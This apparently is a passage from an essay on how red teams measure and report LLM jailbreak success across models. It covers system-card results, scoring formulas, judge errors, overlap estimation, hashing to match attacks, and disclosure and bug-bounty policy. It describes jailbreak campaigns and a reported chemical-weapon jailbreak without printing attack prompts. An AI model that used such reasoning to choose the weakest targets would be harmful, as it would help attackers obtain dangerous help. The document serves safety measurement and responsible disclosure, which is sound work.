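Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times while attempting a hacking task. In another, testers from the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's automated attacker sought answers to 200 queries and got useful information on two. These results use different units (tasks, hours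 and queries), so nobody can merge them into a single p_i.

Even the same measurement can vary greatly with the settings. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions that steer the model), and to 99.53% on Anthropic's website. The failure rates, 5.33% and 0.47%, differ by a factor of about 11. Both tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

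Some published rates cover only one attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter on Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases. This rate gives no information about other techniques.

A report that testers found no jailbreaks is harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said testers had found no universal jailbreaks, but CyberScoop noted that it didn't say whether they had found partial ones. According to SC Media, a private bug bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks, while other outside partners found a handful. One partner, testing Fable's safeguards on an older model, exploited a flaw in Firefox after five days of repeated attempts with custom software. An attacker with a single goal would care about that success,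 even though the jailbreak wasn't universal.

Comparisons in words have a similar problem, because two models can do equally well on one test and very differently on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those of Fable 5.1, and the card for Fable 5.1 uses the same phrase to compare that model with Fable 5. Yet one family of attacks succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

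Outside evaluators use still other units. NIST has reported the share of requests answered, the UK AI Security Institute has reported hours, and FAR.AI has reported dollars. SecureBio's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are unusually easy to interpret because they report variants with and without production filters separately. The overall standard is mediocre. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a Future of Life Institute index that gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, and SpaceXAI a D−.

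| What the report gives | What a reader can calculate for a group of models | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A single success rate | A minimum for the chance of success somewhere, if the goals, attacker and judge fit | Which goals succeeded, and how much further attempts would add |
| A rate at N attempts | The lowest and highest possible chance for an attacker with N attempts on each model | How far the models' failures overlap, and what happens beyond N |
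| Hours or dollars to a universal jailbreak | The lowest average price in the group | How much the price depends on luck, skill and existing tools |
| "None found" | An upper limit, if the report gives the number of independent attempts | Whether partial jailbreaks exist, and which kinds of attack nobody tried |
| A rank | Which model an informed attacker would try first | How far apart the models are, and how weak the weakest is |

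### Scores that combine several results

Some organisations publish composite scores, such as the "Resilience Gap" in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, which measures how far a model's safety score falls under attack. In the benchmark's first version, MLCommons found that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of them got a lower grade. It used the same judge with and without attacks, so each model's two scores are comparable. But a gap of 20 points could mean a fall from 99% to 79% or from 60% to 40%. An attacker's chance of success depends on the score under attack, so the analyst needs that score as well as the gap.

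0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores each jailbreak across several companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives this formula for a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. A jailbreak that affected only one of the ten models could score 6.65 if it worked on every subject and the answers were perfect. Readers therefore can't tell from the score how many models a jailbreak affects, although 0DIN needs that number to calculate the score.

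0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it considers those three too willing to break content policies. That makes sense for a company that pays for new discoveries. But an estimate of the chance that an attacker succeeds on some model needs to include results from such models, because they contribute the most to it.

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with industry partners. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals a notorious software flaw from 2021 scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, but it would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw.

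A scale like this helps a company decide how urgently to respond, but it defines success poorly for an estimate that covers several models. If C and D offer the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of either could get a low score because the other is available, a problem that a fixed standard avoids.

### The minimum to publish

Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for comparing success rates already imply much of what a report should contain. A red team could publish most of it as a short document and one data file:

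| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, filters, way of getting access, and dates of the test |
| Attacker | Skill, hours, money, number of attempts allowed, and the rule for stopping |
| Results | Successes and attempts for each goal and, for reusable jailbreaks, for each candidate |
| Judge | The standard of success, and the judge's error rates on each model with the sample sizes |
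| Failed searches | Every search that found nothing, and every candidate dropped early |

The model entry should name the model that answered. CyberScoop reports that Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, so a person using Fable may get an answer from Opus. Results should also include a record that others can check, because people may dispute whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable's launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

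Timm and colleagues come close to this minimum. They report the week in which they tested each model and the model's reasoning level, which sets how long it works on a problem before answering. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so an analyst can tell that an attacker who chose a lower level might succeed more often than the published counts suggest.

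They also show why a paper should report the judge's errors separately for each model. Their judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes overall, but 4.6% of those on Gemini. Suppose the judges reported a success rate of 5% for Gemini. Correcting it with the overall error rates gives 3.6%, but using Gemini's own error rates gives 0.6%. Sample sizes matter too. In biology, the judges wrongly flagged none of the failed attacks, but people had labelled only 19 responses there as failures, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 17%.

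The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can bias the reported success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and many red teams each stop at their first success and report one divided by their number of attempts. Some will succeed early by luck and report 10% or 100%, so the average reported rate will be about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. A team that fixes the number of attempts in advance avoids this bias, and a reader who knows the stopping rule can correct for it.

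Leaving out failed searches has a similar effect. If ten teams each test 100 candidates and only one team finds a single jailbreak, the combined rate is one in 1,000. If only the successful team publishes, readers will see a rate of one in 100.

### What to add for combining models

A red team that has run the same attacks on every model should publish how many attacks worked on both models in each pair. It should also publish how many worked on at least one model. For twenty models, that single count is far more useful than the 190 pairwise counts.

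FAR.AI's test shows how much it could help to report the number of candidates that worked on both models. Among the random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals show only that between 63 and 81 worked on at least one of the two models, so an attacker who drew 20 such candidates would have a 73% to 82% chance of finding one that did. For the 500 handmade candidates, the totals of 385 and 231 show only that between 116 and 231 worked on both models. Timm and colleagues ran the same candidates on each model, so they could replace these ranges with exact counts.

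The counts should list failed attacks separately from attacks that nobody ran. In FAR.AI's test, a candidate that would work on 75% of all goals had only about a 3% chance of failing the first check, so treating dropped candidates as failures adds little error. A stricter first check could discard many working jailbreaks, and treating those as failures would distort the overlap.

#### Matching attacks without revealing them

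Often no single team has tested every model. If one team has tested C and another has tested D, they can still measure the overlap by finding the attacks they have in common. They need identifiers to do this without showing each other the attacks.

A cryptographic hash can provide them. It is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to recover a long, unknown text from its string. Each team hashes its jailbreaks, and the two teams compare the strings. Someone who suspects that a team used a particular jailbreak from a forum could hash it and look for a match, so the teams should also include a secret key in the calculation.

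Hashes match only when the texts are identical, so a jailbreak with one word changed would look like a separate attack and the measured overlap would be too low. The teams therefore also need a label for each family of attack, which a coordinator with access to the texts could assign. Both teams also have to include their failures.

### A report on the four models

Suppose the red team's records for the four-model example show that one of C's two universal jailbreaks was also among D's seven. The published summary could then look like this:

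| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | The chance that one attacker gets acceptable answers to at least 54 of 72 biology goals from a single model |
| Attacker | No laboratory training, 80 hours over two weeks, ordinary paid accounts, $2,000 for AI, 20 candidate jailbreaks |
| Models | A, B, C and D, as available to the public on 1 December 2026 |
| Test | The same 400 candidates on each model, with no early stopping |
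| Judge | Biologists checked all flagged responses and a random sample of the others |
| Universal jailbreaks | A: 0, B: 0, C: 2, D: 7. One worked on both C and D, so eight candidates worked on at least one model |
| Chance for each model | A: 1%, B: 2%, C: 10%, D: 30%. The figures for A and B are judgements, and the test alone allows up to 14% for each |
| Range from the separate rates | 30% to 43% |
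| If the models were independent | 38.9% |
| With the measured overlap | 33% to 36% |
| Best estimate, with 95% interval | 40% (17% to 69%) |
| Left out | Model E, which nobody has tested. If it is as weak as D, the independence figure rises to 57%. The estimate also excludes attackers who combine answers from several models |

The 33% comes from counting candidates directly. Eight of the 400, or 2%, worked on at least one model, so an attacker with 20 candidates has a 1 − 0.98^20 chance of success. A could add at most 1 percentage point and B at most 2, which gives the upper figure of 36%. This range differs slightly from the earlier 32% to 35%, which assumed that attacks succeeded on both C and D 8% of the time.

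The best estimate is higher because, as in the earlier simulation, it allows for an attacker who is better than the red team. The analyst also treats the 2% as uncertain, using a prior with a mean of 1% and as much weight as 100 tests. Measuring the overlap barely narrowed the interval, which was 17% to 70% without that data. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the attacker's skill and from having only eight successful candidates.

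A correct one-sentence summary would be: "We estimate a 40% chance (95% interval 17% to 69%) that one attacker of the stated kind could have got the specified biological help from at least one of models A, B, C and D on 1 December 2026."

A journalist might shorten this to "40% of attacks on AI models succeed", which is wrong because only 2% of the candidates worked on any model. The 40% is the chance that one attacker, who tries 20 candidates and may be more skilled than the red team, succeeds on at least one model. Another common mistake would be "Models A and B can't be jailbroken". The red team's 400 failures are compatible with this attacker having a chance of up to 14% on each.

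### The case against openness

A public ranking could send attackers to the weakest model. An attacker who would otherwise pick one of the four models at random and never switch would raise their chance of success from 10.8% to 30% if the ranking led them to choose D. An attacker who would have tried all four anyway benefits from the ranking only if failed attempts risk getting them caught.

The ranking also puts pressure on D's company. If it responds by cutting D's p_i to 10%, an attacker who uses the ranking to choose a single model has a 10% chance of success, slightly less than the 10.8% chance from choosing at random before publication. The danger is greatest between publication and repair, so there is good reason to tell the company first. But secrecy doesn't protect a weak model for long, because attackers can try a few known jailbreaks on each model, at roughly ten cents per attempt,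 and work out the ranking themselves.

Detailed results are more dangerous to publish than a ranking because they show attackers which goals a model answered and how often each named technique succeeded. FAR.AI therefore disclosed its results in stages. It first sent the developers an unredacted version of its results, then published a version that omits the operational details and, in some charts, identifies techniques only by number. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version.

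Private sharing would also work for the records of each attempt. An analyst could send a calculation to the organisation that holds them, which would run it and return only the totals. Most of the numbers needed for a combined estimate, such as the count of eight candidates that worked on at least one model, contain no information about how to carry out an attack. Publishing those counts immediately and keeping the individual attacks private seems the best compromise. Very small counts may still need care if readers could infer from them that a model answers one particular kind of question.

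Delayed release suits attacks that companies have already fixed. 0DIN has added tests based on known jailbreaks from its bounty programme to tools that anyone can use to check a model. However, the companies may have replaced the models by the time outsiders see the data. A fixed deadline is still better than waiting for every company to agree, which would let one company block publication indefinitely by ignoring the problem.

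### Reporting jailbreaks in 2026

Researchers who find a jailbreak often have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

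These agreements make it harder to measure shared weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be allowed to tell anyone except the first company. The companies also grade submissions themselves, using criteria that the researchers can't see, and a company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to grade a jailbreak as minor.

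Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

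Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method or track a report. SpaceXAI gives an email address. When Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

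Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written warning could later help prove that a company had been negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. They also have an interest in more open reporting, because both look for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments. But most of their argument rests on the programmes' published terms, which anyone can check.

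They propose that non-disclosure agreements should allow publication after a fix or a set period, and should always allow reports to governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them by one standard, alert every affected company at once, and publish how many jailbreaks each model has and how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into that centre's process.

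A clearinghouse would not be enough to estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds on at least one model. People send in attacks that worked, so its records would lack the failures needed to calculate each model's success rate and how often the same attack works on several models. It would have to run each submitted jailbreak on every model and record all the results. Even then, the collection would contain only attacks that had worked on some model, so the estimate would still need a separate test with candidate attacks chosen in advance.

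### Who could collect the results

The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. These companies know their own safeguards best and could fix a shared weakness quickly. But an industry body may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass a member, and the company with the weakest model may not belong to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to at least publish how much its members use the agreement.

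Governments could require or encourage wider participation. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks in one place and assess their severity. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the National Security Agency hold monthly meetings with developers. Gray Swan has already worked with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and model developers on a benchmark with 37 scenarios in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Such attacks are a different problem from getting a model to give harmful help, but the benchmark shows that competing companies can agree on a common test.

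An independent evaluator could start soonest, because it can run the same attacks through the companies' public APIs without waiting for their cooperation. FAR.AI has already done this for four developers. A government institute could then hold the detailed records and check the evaluator's totals. The main obstacle is legal and contractual, since asking a model for dangerous information breaks most companies' usage rules and an evaluator could lose its accounts or be sued. Companies could remove it by promising not to penalise good-faith testing. Without such a promise, the companies whose models are easiest to attack could use their rules to stay out of the estimate.
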